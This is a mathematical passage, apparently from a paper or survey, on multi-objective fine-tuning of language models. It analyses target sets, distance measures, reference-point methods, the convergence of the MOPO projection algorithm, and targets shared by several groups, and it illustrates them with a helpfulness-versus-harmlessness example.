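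The first term is again the same for every policy, so the nearest policy maximises z°·s, a weighted sum whose weights are the entries of z°. To find them, minimise Σz_i² subject to Σα_i·z_i^p = 1. At the minimum, the derivatives satisfy 2z_i = λ·p·α_i·z_i^(p−1) for some constant λ. Hence z_i^(2−p) is proportional to α_i, and the weights are proportional to

α_i^(1/(2−p)).

The same formula holds for p = 0. For p = 1, the weights are the designer's own α_i, so a distant target does no harm. For lower exponents, the weights are closer to equal than the designer's, and they become equal as p goes to −∞.

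This can reverse the designer's intention. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and harmlessness 0.1. In the running example, a weighted sum switches between the two extreme outcomes at a ratio of 2 to 1, so a distant target has the following effects.

| p | Weight ratio for a distant target | Outcome for a distant target | Outcome with the highest combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
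| 0 | 3 to 1 | (1.5, 0) | (1.35, 0.30) |
| −1 | 2.08 to 1 | (1.5, 0) | (1.21, 0.57) |
| −2 | 1.73 to 1 | (0, 3) | (1.15, 0.70) |
| −∞ | 1 to 1 | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |

As p falls, the outcome with the highest combined reward shifts gradually, but the outcome for a distant target jumps from one end of the frontier to the other between p = −1 and p = −2.

Theorem 3.3 covers only p = −∞, and a similar guarantee for the combined reward may not hold for other exponents. With p = 0 and equal weights, the combined reward is the geometric mean, and its highest value in the running example is 1.06. The outcome nearest to a target of level c has helpfulness 1.2 − 0.424c, which reaches zero at c = 2.83. At that level the nearest policy always refuses, so its combined reward is zero. With p = −∞, the system still gives some useful answers until c = 6.

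### Using the largest shortfall as the distance

A different way to measure the miss removes the problem for p = −∞. Instead of adding up squared shortfalls, take only the largest one:

D_max(s) = max(c − s₁, …, c − s_m, 0).

The lowest reward has the largest shortfall. So if c ≥ c*, then D_max(s) = c − (the lowest entry of s) for every achievable s, and minimising this distance is the same as maximising the lowest reward for every such c. In the running example, targets of 1, 2 and 6 all give (1, 1).

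Other measures lie between these two. They raise the shortfalls to some power n, add them up and take the n-th root. By steps 1 to 4 of the earlier proof, the lowest reward is at least c* − (m^(1/n) − 1)·(c − c*). For c = 2 in the running example, the lowest reward is 0.5 with n = 1, 0.8 with n = 2, 0.93 with n = 4 and 0.97 with n = 10. But for every finite n, minimising the distance to a sufficiently distant target still amounts to maximising the plain sum of rewards. A higher power only means that the target must be further away before this happens.

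Researchers studied this range of distances for group decisions long before language models existed. *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* starts from a *utopia point*, where each member of a group gets their best possible result, and picks the decision nearest to it. A follow-up, *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, shows that for two people, a small power emphasises the group's total utility and a larger one gives more weight to individual regrets. If the running example's two rewards belonged to two people, the utopia point would be (1.5, 3). The nearest outcome to it is (0.3, 2.4) by ordinary distance, while measuring distance by the largest gap gives the Tchebycheff choice, (0.5, 2).

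The same choice of distance arises when policies are compared in pairs. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) considers the probability that a policy beats each alternative on each criterion. There is always a randomised policy that wins at least half the time against every alternative when there is one criterion, but such a policy may not exist when there are several. The paper therefore defines a *Blackwell winner* as a policy that minimises the worst-case distance to a target set, without specifying the distance function. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) develops a maximum-entropy version and uses it to fine-tune language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

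If the target is a win rate of at least one half on every criterion, the largest-shortfall distance selects the policy with the highest worst win rate. This target is never too low for that purpose, because a policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so its worst win rate can't exceed one half.

### Ties and the reference-point method

One weakness of the largest shortfall is that it ignores every reward except the lowest. Outcomes of (1, 1) and (1, 2) are equally far from a target of 2 for each reward, although the second is better. The squared distance is smaller for (1, 2).

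Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, warns that for this reason designers should use the max-min approach "with extreme care, if at all". The remedy is to add a small multiple of the sum. If b_i is the level that the designer would like reward i to reach, the method maximises

the minimum over i of (s_i − b_i) + ε·Σ(s_i − b_i), for a small ε > 0.

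The sum breaks ties, so (1, 2) now beats (1, 1). It also allows the lowest reward to fall when another reward rises enough. Lowering one reward by δ while raising another by M·δ changes the objective by at least −δ + ε·(M − 1)·δ, which is positive when M exceeds 1 + 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the method accepts the exchange if the gain is more than 101 times the loss. A designer can therefore choose ε by deciding which exchanges would be worthwhile.

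When every b_i equals c, changing c only adds a constant to this objective, so the target level has no effect on the chosen policy, whether or not the policy can reach it. In the running example, the method selects (1, 1) for every c and every ε below 1. When the levels differ across rewards, only the differences between them affect the choice. Levels of (2, 1) and (12, 11) both lead to (1.33, 0.33), where both rewards fall short of their levels by the same amount.

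Rescaling a reward still changes the result, as it does for squared distance, so Wierzbicki first estimates each objective's range and measures progress relative to it. In one version, the user gives two levels for each objective, a *reservation level* that the outcome should reach if at all possible and an *aspiration level* that would be good to reach. The method then measures how far each reward has moved from its reservation level towards its aspiration level. In the running example, reservation levels of (0.5, 0.5) and aspiration levels of (1.2, 2) lead to an outcome of (0.86, 1.28), which is 52% of the way on both rewards. A designer may find this percentage easier to interpret than a distance.

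### The dispute over goal programming

Wierzbicki developed the method in response to a problem with *goal programming*, in which a planner sets a goal for each objective and a computer finds the feasible plan with the smallest deviations from the goals. If the goals are easy to reach, the computer stops at a plan that meets them, even when another plan would be better on every objective. A target set with c below c* has the same weakness.

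Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, compares goal programming with the reference-point method on a small problem with two objectives to minimise, x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 3, subject to 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 30. With goals of (5, 5), goal programming returns (5, 5), whether it minimises the sum of the deviations or the largest one. The reference-point method returns (4.29, 4.29), which is lower on both objectives. Across eight pairs of goals, both versions of goal programming returned inefficient solutions for three. When Ogryczak restricted the variables to whole numbers, the largest-deviation version found an efficient solution for only two of the eight pairs, while the reference-point method found one for all eight.

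Ogryczak traces the difference between goal programming and the reference-point method to the sign of one weight. Goal programming penalises a cost below its goal, or at best ignores it, while the reference-point method rewards it. Ogryczak also removes the need to choose ε by minimising the largest deviation first and using the sum of deviations only to break ties. For a target set with p = −∞, this would mean maximising the lowest reward first and the total second.

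The dispute lasted for years. *An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985) calls the technique a topic of much controversy and tries to identify when it is most defensible. Wierzbicki accepts a psychological argument for goal programming. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people make decisions by setting aspiration levels and looking for options that meet them, instead of maximising a utility function. Setting a goal and trying to come close to it is more natural than stating precise weights.

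One proposed repair was to set the goals too high to reach. *Compromise Solutions in Multicriteria Combinatorial Optimization* (Büsing, Goetzmann and Matuschke, 2011) proves that for a very large class of distance measures, the feasible outcome nearest to the utopia point is always Pareto optimal. Wierzbicki objects that a method which permits only unrealistic goals loses its intuitive appeal. Although high goals prevent waste, the overshoot table shows that under squared distance they also pull the outcome towards the highest total reward and away from the balance the designer asked for.

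Wierzbicki's early paper *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* proposes a function that rewards exceeding the goals and penalises squared shortfalls. This fixes the problem with easy goals but not the one with ambitious goals, because the function reduces to a multiple of the squared distance when every objective falls short. For a target of 2 in the running example, it selects (0.8, 1.4).

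*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) illustrates the intended behaviour with an office where a boss sets goals and the staff draw up plans. If the goals are reachable with something to spare, the staff should use the surplus to improve the plan. If the goals are just reachable, the staff must include a plan that meets them exactly. If the goals are out of reach, the staff should come as close as possible, and may decide for themselves what "close" means. The 1998 report specifies that outcomes should be "uniformly close" to the goals, which fits measuring distance by the largest shortfall better than by squared distance.

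### Smoothing the largest shortfall

The largest shortfall is harder to minimise by gradient methods than the squared distance. Its gradient puts all the weight on the lowest reward, and the weight jumps to another objective as soon as that one becomes the lowest. A common compromise replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

F(s) = μ·log[exp((c − s₁)/μ) + … + exp((c − s_m)/μ)], for some μ > 0.

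The function F is at least the largest of the differences c − s_i, and exceeds it by at most μ·log m. The policy that minimises F therefore has a lowest reward of at least c* − μ·log m, which follows from comparing it with the max-min policy as in the proof of Theorem 3.3. The level c adds the same constant to F for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy minimises F. In the running example, the lowest reward is 0.977 when μ = 0.1 and 0.77 when μ = 1.

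The smoothing parameter μ has the same role here as the overshoot had for squared distance. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a weighted version of this function and notes that it approaches the largest weighted deviation as μ goes to zero and a weighted sum as μ grows. The method rescales every objective to between 0 and 1 and fixes the reference level above 1, so its target is unreachable by design. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a smooth version only to policies that satisfy safety constraints. Depending on the designer's preferences, it can still select any efficient policy among the safe ones.

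A designer who cares only about the lowest reward therefore has little reason to minimise squared distance to a target that may be far out of reach. Squared distance makes more sense when c is close to c*, or when the designer would accept a slightly lower minimum for a large improvement in other rewards.

### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Training rarely finds the nearest policy exactly. Suppose it finds one whose distance is at most D* + ε, and let h be its list of shortfalls and g the list for a nearest policy. The distance between the two lists can be much larger than ε:

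‖h − g‖ ≤ √(2D*·ε + ε²).

To prove this, consider all the differences z − s between a point z of the target and a vector s in the enlarged achievable set. They form a convex set, which contains h, and g is its shortest member. Moving from g towards h therefore can't shorten the vector at first, which means that g·(h − g) ≥ 0. Expanding the square gives

‖h‖² = ‖g‖² + 2g·(h − g) + ‖h − g‖² ≥ D*² + ‖h − g‖².

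Since ‖h‖ is at most D* + ε, the squared difference ‖h − g‖² is at most (D* + ε)² − D*², which is 2D*·ε + ε².

For a reachable target, D* is zero and the bound is ε, so a distance of 0.01 means that every reward is no more than 0.01 below the target level. For an unreachable target, the square root makes a small training error matter more. With c = 2 in the running example, D* is 1.342, and an excess of 0.01 allows the shortfalls to differ from the nearest policy's by 0.164. The bound is exact here because the frontier is a straight line at right angles to the gap. A policy that earns (0.73, 1.55) is less than 1% further from the target than the nearest policy, but it earns 0.07 less helpfulness.

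The balance between the rewards may shift noticeably while the distance barely changes. Two training runs with nearly the same distance can therefore produce rather different systems, so it is worth comparing their individual rewards before choosing one. The largest-shortfall distance avoids this problem for the lowest reward, because a policy within ε of the optimal distance has a lowest reward of at least c* − ε. The other rewards may still vary widely.

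### Finding a good target level

Choosing c would be simpler if the designer knew c*. Xiong and Singh leave c to be provided by people or determined by tuning. One way to tune c is to start at a clearly reachable level and raise it until the smallest distance is no longer zero. In the running example, with steps of 0.1, the smallest distance stays at zero up to c = 1 and is 0.13 at c = 1.1.

Measured distances are never exactly zero, because they come from a finite sample of responses and an imperfectly trained policy. But the distance grows quickly enough above c* to make the search practical. No policy has a lowest reward above c*, so for c > c* every policy has a shortfall of at least c − c* on some reward. Step 2 of the proof of Theorem 3.3 supplies an upper limit:

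c − c* ≤ D* ≤ √m·(c − c*).

If the designer accepts any level with a measured distance of at most 0.01, and the measurement is accurate, the accepted level is at most 0.01 above c*.

A run with a target that is too high also helps to locate c*. Its lowest reward is a lower bound, since some policy has achieved it. If the run found the nearest policy, with shortfalls h₁, …, h_m, the inequality behind the convexity bound gives an upper bound as well:

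c* ≤ c − (h₁² + … + h_m²)/(h₁ + … + h_m).

At c = 2 in the running example, the shortfalls are 1.2 and 0.6. The sum of their squares divided by their sum is 1.8/1.8 = 1, so c* is at most 2 − 1 = 1, which is its exact value. The designer can use this upper bound as the next target and repeat the calculation. Starting from c = 10, where the nearest outcome is (0, 3) and the shortfalls are 10 and 7, the next two targets are 1.24 and 1. With m objectives, each repetition removes at least a fraction 1/√m of the remaining overshoot, which is 71% for two objectives and 20% for 25.

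The upper bound is valid only if training found the nearest policy. For a run with c = 2 that stalled at (0, 3), the formula would wrongly give c* ≤ 0. Before lowering the target, a designer should therefore check the bound against the best weighted reward, using the weights (h₁, …, h_m) divided by their sum.

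## The projection algorithm and its convergence

The guarantees on the lowest reward apply only to a policy at or near the smallest attainable distance from the target set, so a designer needs a method that finds one. Xiong and Singh propose Multi-Objective Projection Optimization (MOPO), which turns the search into a series of weighted-sum problems that standard training methods can already handle. The gap between the average reward vector and the target set determines the weights for the next problem. Agnihotri and colleagues' 2025 method, Multi-Objective Preference Optimization, has the same acronym but maximises a primary objective subject to thresholds.

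### One round of the algorithm

MOPO can start from any policy π₁. Round t then adds a policy π_t in four steps.

1. Average the reward vectors of all the policies so far. Call the result s̄.
2. Find the projection Π_W(s̄), the point of the target set nearest to that average.
3. Use the gap Π_W(s̄) − s̄ as a list of weights, one per objective.
4. Find the policy π_t that maximises the weighted sum of rewards with those weights.

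After T rounds, the algorithm returns the even mixture of all T policies, which picks one of them at random for each response.

The gap is the direction in which the squared distance falls fastest, and none of its entries is negative, so step 4 is always an ordinary weighted-sum problem. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. If the average is in W, the gap is zero and training can stop.

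The t-th policy moves the average a fraction 1/t of the way towards its own reward vector. This makes MOPO an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimisation, which repeatedly minimises a linear approximation of a function and takes a short step towards the minimiser of that approximation.

### A run with an unreachable target

In the running example without a penalty, suppose the target is at least 2 on both rewards and the first policy always refuses. For this target, the weight on each reward is the amount by which its average falls short of 2. Always answering usefully is best when the weight on helpfulness is more than twice the weight on harmlessness, and always refusing is best when it is less than twice.

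| Round | Policy added | Average so far | Distance | Weights for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always refuse | (0, 3) | 2.000 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | Always answer usefully | (0.75, 1.5) | 1.346 | (1.25, 0.5) |
| 3 | Always answer usefully | (1, 1) | 1.414 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | Always refuse | (0.75, 1.5) | 1.346 | (1.25, 0.5) |
| 5 | Always answer usefully | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.360 | (1.1, 0.8) |
| 6 | Always refuse | (0.75, 1.5) | 1.346 | (1.25, 0.5) |
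| 7 | Always answer usefully | (0.86, 1.29) | 1.348 | (1.14, 0.71) |

The distance rises in some rounds, such as round 3, where a step of one third is too long. The policies keep alternating until round 15, when eight useful policies and seven refusing ones average exactly (0.8, 1.4), the nearest outcome to the target. After that, the share of useful policies stays within 1/t of 8/15, so the average converges to that outcome.

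The mixture is closer to the target than either of the policies in it. It is 1.342 away, while the useful policy is 2.06 away and the refusing policy is 2 away. A designer who keeps only the policy from the last round, as one would after ordinary training, therefore gets one of these two policies instead of the mixture. Training once more with the final weights doesn't help, because they are in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives every outcome on the frontier the same weighted sum.

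### Combining single-objective policies

As described so far, every round needs a new training run. The penalty for drift makes this unnecessary. When β > 0, the best policy for objective i alone is

π_i(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(r_i(x, y)/β).

The best policy for a weighted sum has the same form, with the weighted reward in the exponent. If the weights w₁, …, w_m add up to 1, that exponential splits into a product with one factor per objective, and

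π_w(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ × … × π_m(y | x)^w_m.

A developer can therefore train m policies once, one for each objective, and build the policy for any weights by multiplying powers of their probabilities. The entries of the gap from step 3 usually don't add up to 1, so the developer first divides them by their sum. A mixture of 100 rounds needs only the m trained policies and 100 lists of weights. Xiong and Singh use this to make a practical version of the algorithm that is "nearly training-free" once the single-objective policies exist.

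In the running example with β = 0.5 and a starting model that answers usefully half the time, the policy trained only for helpfulness answers usefully 95.3% of the time. The one trained only for harmlessness does so 0.25% of the time. With weights of (0.75, 0.25), the product formula averages their log-odds, which are 3 and −6:

0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−6) = 0.75.

Log-odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 68%, which matches a direct calculation of the best policy for these weights. The formula fails when β = 0, because each single-objective policy then gives only the response with the highest reward for its objective. Since these responses differ, the product is zero for every response.

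Multiplying policies gives different results from mixing them. An even mixture of these two policies gives a useful answer 48% of the time, while a product with equal weights does so 18% of the time. MOPO multiplies policies within each round and mixes them across rounds.

The algorithm still needs the reward vector of each new policy, which developers can estimate by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward models. Xiong and Singh point out that the framework also adapts to training without explicit rewards. Rearranging the formula for π_i shows why this is possible:

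r_i(x, y) = β·log[π_i(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine the last term, but computing the reward vector requires only that term's average over prompts. This average follows from the convention that a baseline policy earns a fixed average reward. Suppose the starting model is the baseline and earns 0.75 on helpfulness. The first term is 0.32 for the useful answer and −1.18 for the refusal, which averages −0.43 under the baseline. The last term's average is therefore 0.75 + 0.43 = 1.18, and adding it to the first term gives 1.5 and 0, the original helpfulness scores.

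The penalty also makes the run smoother. Starting again from a policy that always refuses, with β = 0.5 and a target of 2, MOPO puts all the weight on helpfulness in round 2. In round 3, the weights are in the ratio 1.58 to 0.73, and the new policy answers usefully 54% of the time. It is 1.344 from the target, while the nearest possible policy is 1.343 away. So the latest policy can be very good when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.05, small changes in the weights again switch the policy from one extreme to the other.

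The average that MOPO tracks can look much worse than the policy it returns. After these three rounds, the average reward vector is (0.55, 1.31), at a distance of 1.61 from the target, because it includes large penalties for the two extreme policies. The mixture of the three policies gives a useful answer almost exactly half the time, like the starting model, so it incurs almost no penalty. Its reward vector is (0.75, 1.51), at a distance of 1.347.

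### Why the distance converges

Let d_t be the distance from W to the average after t rounds, and let z be the projection of the average s̄ after T − 1 rounds. Assume for now that the rewards are known exactly and that step 4 always finds the best policy. The proof follows Blackwell's. Since z is a point of W, the new distance is no more than the distance from the new average to z. Multiplying by T and separating the new policy from the old ones gives

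(T·d_T)² ≤ ‖(T − 1)(s̄ − z) + (S(π_T) − z)‖².

Expanding the square produces three terms. The first is ((T − 1)·d_(T−1))². The last is ‖S(π_T) − z‖², which is at most C² for some constant C because rewards are bounded. The middle term shows how the new policy changes the distance. If u is the gap scaled to length 1, this term equals

2(T − 1)·d_(T−1)·(u·z − u·S(π_T)).

No point of W has a smaller weighted sum than z, and no policy has a larger weighted reward than π_T. The final bracket is therefore the difference between the least weighted value in the target and the best that any policy achieves, which by Xiong and Singh's Lemma B.1 never exceeds D*. Replacing the bracket by D* and adding D*² to complete the square gives

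(T·d_T)² ≤ ((T − 1)·d_(T−1) + D*)² + C².

It follows by induction that T·d_T ≤ T·D* + C√T. If this holds after T − 1 rounds, the right-hand side above is at most

(T·D* + C√(T − 1))² + C² ≤ (T·D* + C√T)².

Dividing by T gives the main result:

d_T ≤ D* + C/√T.

With a penalty, the returned mixture is at least as close to the target as the average is, so the bound also applies to it. If some policy reaches the target, D* is zero and the distance itself goes to zero. With a target of 1 in the running example, the same starting policy leads to (0.75, 1.5) and then to (1, 1), so MOPO reaches the target in round 3.

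D* appears in the bound but not in the algorithm. As in the game against an opponent, projecting onto W or onto its smallest reachable expansion gives the same direction, so MOPO would choose the same next policy for either target.

Errors in step 4 do not build up over the rounds. If the weights have length 1 and each new policy's weighted reward is within η of the best, then D* + η replaces D* in the proof and the final bound becomes D* + η + C/√T. More rounds do not reduce η, so a training method that is always slightly off leaves the result slightly off.

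### A faster rate for unreachable targets

In the traced run, C is about 3.04, so after 100 rounds the bound allows an excess distance of 0.30, while the actual excess is below 0.001. Part of the difference comes from how simple the example is, but the Frank–Wolfe view also gives a tighter general bound when D* is positive.

Write g_t = d_t² − D*², and let L be the largest distance between two achievable reward vectors. Moving s̄ by a step h changes the squared distance by at most 2(s̄ − z)·h + ‖h‖². In round T, the step is (S(π_T) − s̄)/T. The policy π_T makes the first term at least as low as a nearest policy would, and convexity then bounds that term by −g_(T−1)/T. The result is

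g_T ≤ (1 − 1/T)·g_(T−1) + L²/T².

Multiplying by T and adding up the rounds gives T·g_T ≤ g₁ + L²·log T. Since g_T is at least 2D*·(d_T − D*),

d_T − D* ≤ (g₁ + L²·log T)/(2D*·T).

For a fixed positive D*, this bound shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. In the running example, L² is 11.25 and g₁ is 2.2. After 10,000 rounds, the first bound on the excess is 0.030 and the second is 0.004. The second bound also limits how far the balance between the rewards can be from the right one. Since g₁₀₀₀₀ is at most 0.0106, the list of shortfalls is within √0.0106 ≈ 0.10 of the nearest policy's. When D* is close to zero, dividing by 2D* makes the second bound too large to be useful, and the first is better.

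### Learning the rewards from comparisons

In practice, the rewards come from models fitted to human choices. Xiong and Singh cover two cases, one of which is offline training (Theorem 5.1), where a fixed dataset contains M comparisons for each objective. The excess over D* then has an optimisation error, which shrinks as the number of rounds T grows, and a statistical error, which shrinks as M grows.

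A simplified calculation shows how the two errors combine. Suppose the estimated average reward is within ε of the true one, on every objective and for every policy. Estimated and true reward vectors then differ by at most √m·ε. This can raise the smallest attainable distance by that much, and it can make the returned policy look that much closer than it is. Hence

true distance ≤ D* + C/√T + 2√m·ε.

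More rounds cannot reduce the last term. If 1,000 rounds have made the optimisation error much smaller than the statistical error, the developer should spend the remaining budget on comparisons.

Estimating the difference between two scores can take a very large number of comparisons when the scores are far apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 3 points wins 95% of comparisons, and 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.15 for the estimated lead. A lead of 10 points wins 99.995% of the time, so 1,000 comparisons will probably contain no losses and are too few to distinguish a lead of 10 from a lead of 20. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 would take about a million comparisons. In general, the number needed grows in proportion to e^z for a large lead z, so a guarantee that covers every possible dataset must include a factor exponential in the range of the rewards.

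A dataset's coverage matters as much as its size. If it contains no refusals, no number of comparisons can show how harmless a refusal is. An offline guarantee is therefore useful only if the data include responses similar to those a good policy would give.

These bounds describe the worst case, and the actual loss may be tiny. In the running example, suppose the harmlessness model scores a refusal at 3.15 instead of 3, which is off by one standard error. With a target of 2, MOPO then settles at true rewards of (0.82, 1.37) instead of (0.8, 1.4). The distance rises by only 0.0005, whereas the simplified bound allows 0.42.

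Theorem 5.4 covers online training, where the system collects new comparisons as it goes, including the case where it has to learn the importance weights α₁, …, α_m that define the target set. The framework achieves what Xiong and Singh call sublinear regret, which means that the total excess distance over all rounds grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess per round tends to zero.

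Online collection can fill gaps in the data, but only if the system tries the missing responses, and a starting model may almost never produce them. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the closed-form optimal policy can make a response up to e^(R/β) times as likely as under the starting model. With R = 3, this factor is about 400 at β = 0.5 and about 10²⁶ at β = 0.05. A guarantee that depends on this factor shows that the error eventually vanishes, but for a typical small β, a developer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to buy.

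Learning the importance weights adds another error, because the target moves with the estimates. This error is absent for p = −∞, where the weights have no effect, but it can be large for p = 0 when one weight is small. Suppose harmlessness is 5% below the target level c and helpfulness has to make up for it. Helpfulness then has to be 1.59 times c if its weight is 0.1, and 2.65 times c if its weight is 0.05. An estimation error of 0.05 in the weights can therefore move the boundary of the target a long way.

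### Rates when the environment is unknown

Yu and colleagues proved convergence to D* in this form several years earlier, for agents that know the rewards but have to learn how their actions change the state. In each episode, their agent chooses a direction based on its average return so far, uses that direction to weight the rewards into a single reward, plans for it, and then updates its estimates from the outcome. Unlike MOPO, it uses the returns it actually received, which are noisy.

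Suppose there are m objectives, H steps per episode, N situations, A actions for the agent and O for the opponent. If the target is δ-approachable, Theorem 2 states that, with high probability, the distance after K episodes is at most δ plus a term of order

√(min(m, N)·m·H⁴·N·A·O/K),

leaving out a logarithmic factor.

Theorem 4 removes the opponent, which reduces the error to the order of

√(min(m, N)·m·H³·N·A/K).

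The factor O disappears because there are no opponent actions to learn about. One factor of H also disappears because the agent can estimate how much its future return varies and explore less where it varies little. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent can't do this against an opponent whose policy is unknown. With two objectives, 10 steps, 100 situations and 5 actions per player, returns range from 0 to 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 1 then takes about 100 million episodes with an opponent and 2 million without.

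The second rate is nearly the best possible. No algorithm can in general improve on the order of √(H³·N·A/K), so when m is at most N, only the dependence on the number of objectives is unresolved. Yu and colleagues leave a gap of √m between the rate they achieve and the lower bound they prove.

None of these rates is informative for a language model that picks one token at a time, because each text it could have written so far is a separate situation, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with length. Xiong and Singh avoid this by treating a whole response as one action, but this moves the difficulty to the reward models, which have to score responses that nobody has compared.

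Yu and colleagues also address the fact that a target set doesn't specify which acceptable outcome to prefer. Their Theorem 5 shows that an agent without an opponent can approach a reachable target while minimising a convex cost, provided the boundaries of the target and the achievable set cross at an angle. In the running example, the geometric-mean target at its highest reachable level, 1.06, fails this condition because it only touches the triangle at (0.75, 1.5). Near such a point, an agent can lower its cost by moving far along the frontier while staying very close to the target. The guarantee on the cost weakens as the boundaries get closer to tangent.

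### Updating the weights without a projection

For p = −∞, the projection is trivial, but for other targets it can require solving an optimisation problem in every round. Yu and colleagues give an alternative that only needs the point of W with the smallest weighted sum. The algorithm keeps a current list of weights u_t and updates it directly. With the signs reversed to suit rewards, the update is

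u_(t+1) = u_t + η_t·(z_t − S(π_t)),

where z_t is the point of W that minimises u_t·z, π_t is the best policy for the weights u_t, and the step size η_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. If the new list is longer than 1, the algorithm scales it back to length 1. For the upward-unlimited targets used here, it also has to replace any negative weight with zero first.

When the target is "at least c on every reward", z_t can always be the corner (c, …, c). Each weight then rises when the latest policy scores below c on that reward and falls when it scores above c. In the running example with c = 2, η_t = 0.4/√t and all the initial weight on helpfulness, the policies again alternate between always answering usefully and always refusing, and the average reward vector after eight rounds is (0.75, 1.5).

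The proof is shorter than Blackwell's. By Shimkin's formula, the distance is the largest gap that any list of weights can produce. The maximising weights are unknown, so the algorithm uses u₁, …, u_T instead. A standard result on online gradient methods bounds the resulting disadvantage, averaged over T rounds, by a term of order 1/√T. In each round, the gap for the weights used is at most D*, again by Lemma B.1. So the distance is at most D* plus a term of order 1/√T. Theorem 3, the version for unknown environments, has the same rate as Theorem 2.

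This saves time when the projection is the slow step. A chat assistant has only a handful of objectives, and projecting a vector that short takes far less computing than sampling and scoring responses. Developers of language models would therefore save little time, and they would have one more parameter to choose, the step size.

### One policy that keeps learning

MOPO solves a complete weighted-sum problem in each round, which takes too long for a controller that has to learn while it operates. The algorithm in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025) instead continually adjusts a single policy. The step sizes for the direction shrink faster than those for the policy, so the policy can become nearly optimal for one direction before the direction changes much.

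Misra and colleagues study a setting with an adversary and a continuous range of states, such as room temperatures. Mannor and Shimkin's method changes direction whenever play returns to a reference state, but an exact temperature may never recur. Misra and colleagues therefore change direction when the system returns to a region of states, and require a minimum number of steps between changes. They assume that the system always tends to drift back to that region, which limits the waiting times.

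Their guarantee is that the long-run distance to the target is no larger than the amount by which the learner keeps missing Blackwell's condition. The proof enlarges the target by a margin just above that amount and then applies Blackwell's argument to the enlarged set. They divide the miss into four parts:

- the policy is not yet the best in its class for the current direction,
- even the best policy in the class may not be good enough,
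- the current direction lags behind the exact one,
- a cycle may start and end in different situations within the region.

A longer minimum cycle reduces the last part. The first and third parts vanish if learning converges, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. The second remains however long the controller learns, and it adds to the distance for a network with limited behaviours.

They tested the method in a simulated 50 m² room with a heat pump, where an adversary controlled occupancy and shifted the outdoor temperature. The target limited discomfort to 0.5 degrees, humidity violations to 0.03 and energy cost to €0.20 an hour. The table shows the results after 180 simulated days, averaged over 12 runs.

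| Method | Distance to target | Discomfort | Humidity violation | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.524 | 0.029 | €0.207 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.116 | 0.612 | 0.020 | €0.195 |
| Mannor and Shimkin, 15 learners | 0.209 | 0.658 | 0.036 | €0.209 |
| Comfort maximised under constraints | 0.316 | 0.804 | 0.012 | €0.201 |
| Thermostat | 3.208 | 0.003 | 0.190 | €0.115 |

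The single learner came closest, partly because each of the 15 learners received only a share of the experience. Its lead over fixed equal weights is less certain, at about twice the standard error of the difference, assuming the runs are independent. The thermostat beat every other method on comfort and cost, and its poor result depends heavily on the researchers' choice to multiply humidity by 20 before measuring distance. Without any rescaling, its average results would be 0.16 from the target, about as close as the 15 learners and closer than the constrained method.

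In a second test, Misra and colleagues tightened the comfort and humidity limits at day 120 and allowed a higher cost. The controller started moving towards the new target without retuning, but its distance from the target levelled off above zero. They attribute this to the limits of the policy class. Their guarantee, like Blackwell's, applies to the average over the whole run, so an operator who stops the learning and keeps only the latest policy cannot be sure it performs as well as that average.

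## Targets set by several groups

When several groups share one model, they may disagree about what counts as good enough. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of departments in one company and hospitals in one city, which share core values but have slightly different priorities, and for which separate models would cost too much. Xiong and Singh extend their framework to such cases. All groups use the same reward models, so they agree on how helpful or harmless a response is. But each group n chooses its own importance weights, aggregation exponent and target level, and so has its own target set W_n. Let D_n(s) be the distance from a reward vector s to W_n.

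In the running example, suppose group A wants a helpfulness of at least 1.2 and group B wants a harmlessness of at least 1.5. Each demand sets a minimum for a weighted average that puts all the weight on one reward. The outcome (1.2, 0.6) satisfies A and (0.75, 1.5) satisfies B. No policy satisfies both, because 2 × helpfulness + harmlessness can be at most 3, and meeting both demands would require at least 2 × 1.2 + 1.5 = 3.9.

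### Consensus and malfare

One goal that Xiong and Singh propose is *consensus*, getting as close as possible to the intersection of all the target sets, which contains the reward vectors that every group accepts. The intersection is closed and convex, so the results for a single target set apply to it unchanged. In the example, the nearest achievable outcome is (0.84, 1.32), at a distance of 0.40. Group A falls 0.36 short and group B 0.18.

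If no group objects to a higher reward, the intersection of the groups' target sets is never empty. Let c_max be the highest target level that any group sets. The vector (c_max, …, c_max) has a combined reward of c_max for any weights and any exponent, so every group accepts it. The groups' targets can therefore fail to be met together only if no policy achieves a reward vector in the intersection. If groups could object to a higher reward, the intersection could be empty. For example, if one shopper wants exactly ten pieces of fruit and another wants exactly twelve, no basket satisfies both.

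The other goal is to minimise *malfare*, Cousins's term for a measure of overall harm. With N groups, it is

(ζ₁·D₁(s)^(2q) + … + ζ_N·D_N(s)^(2q))^(1/(2q)), for q ≥ 1,

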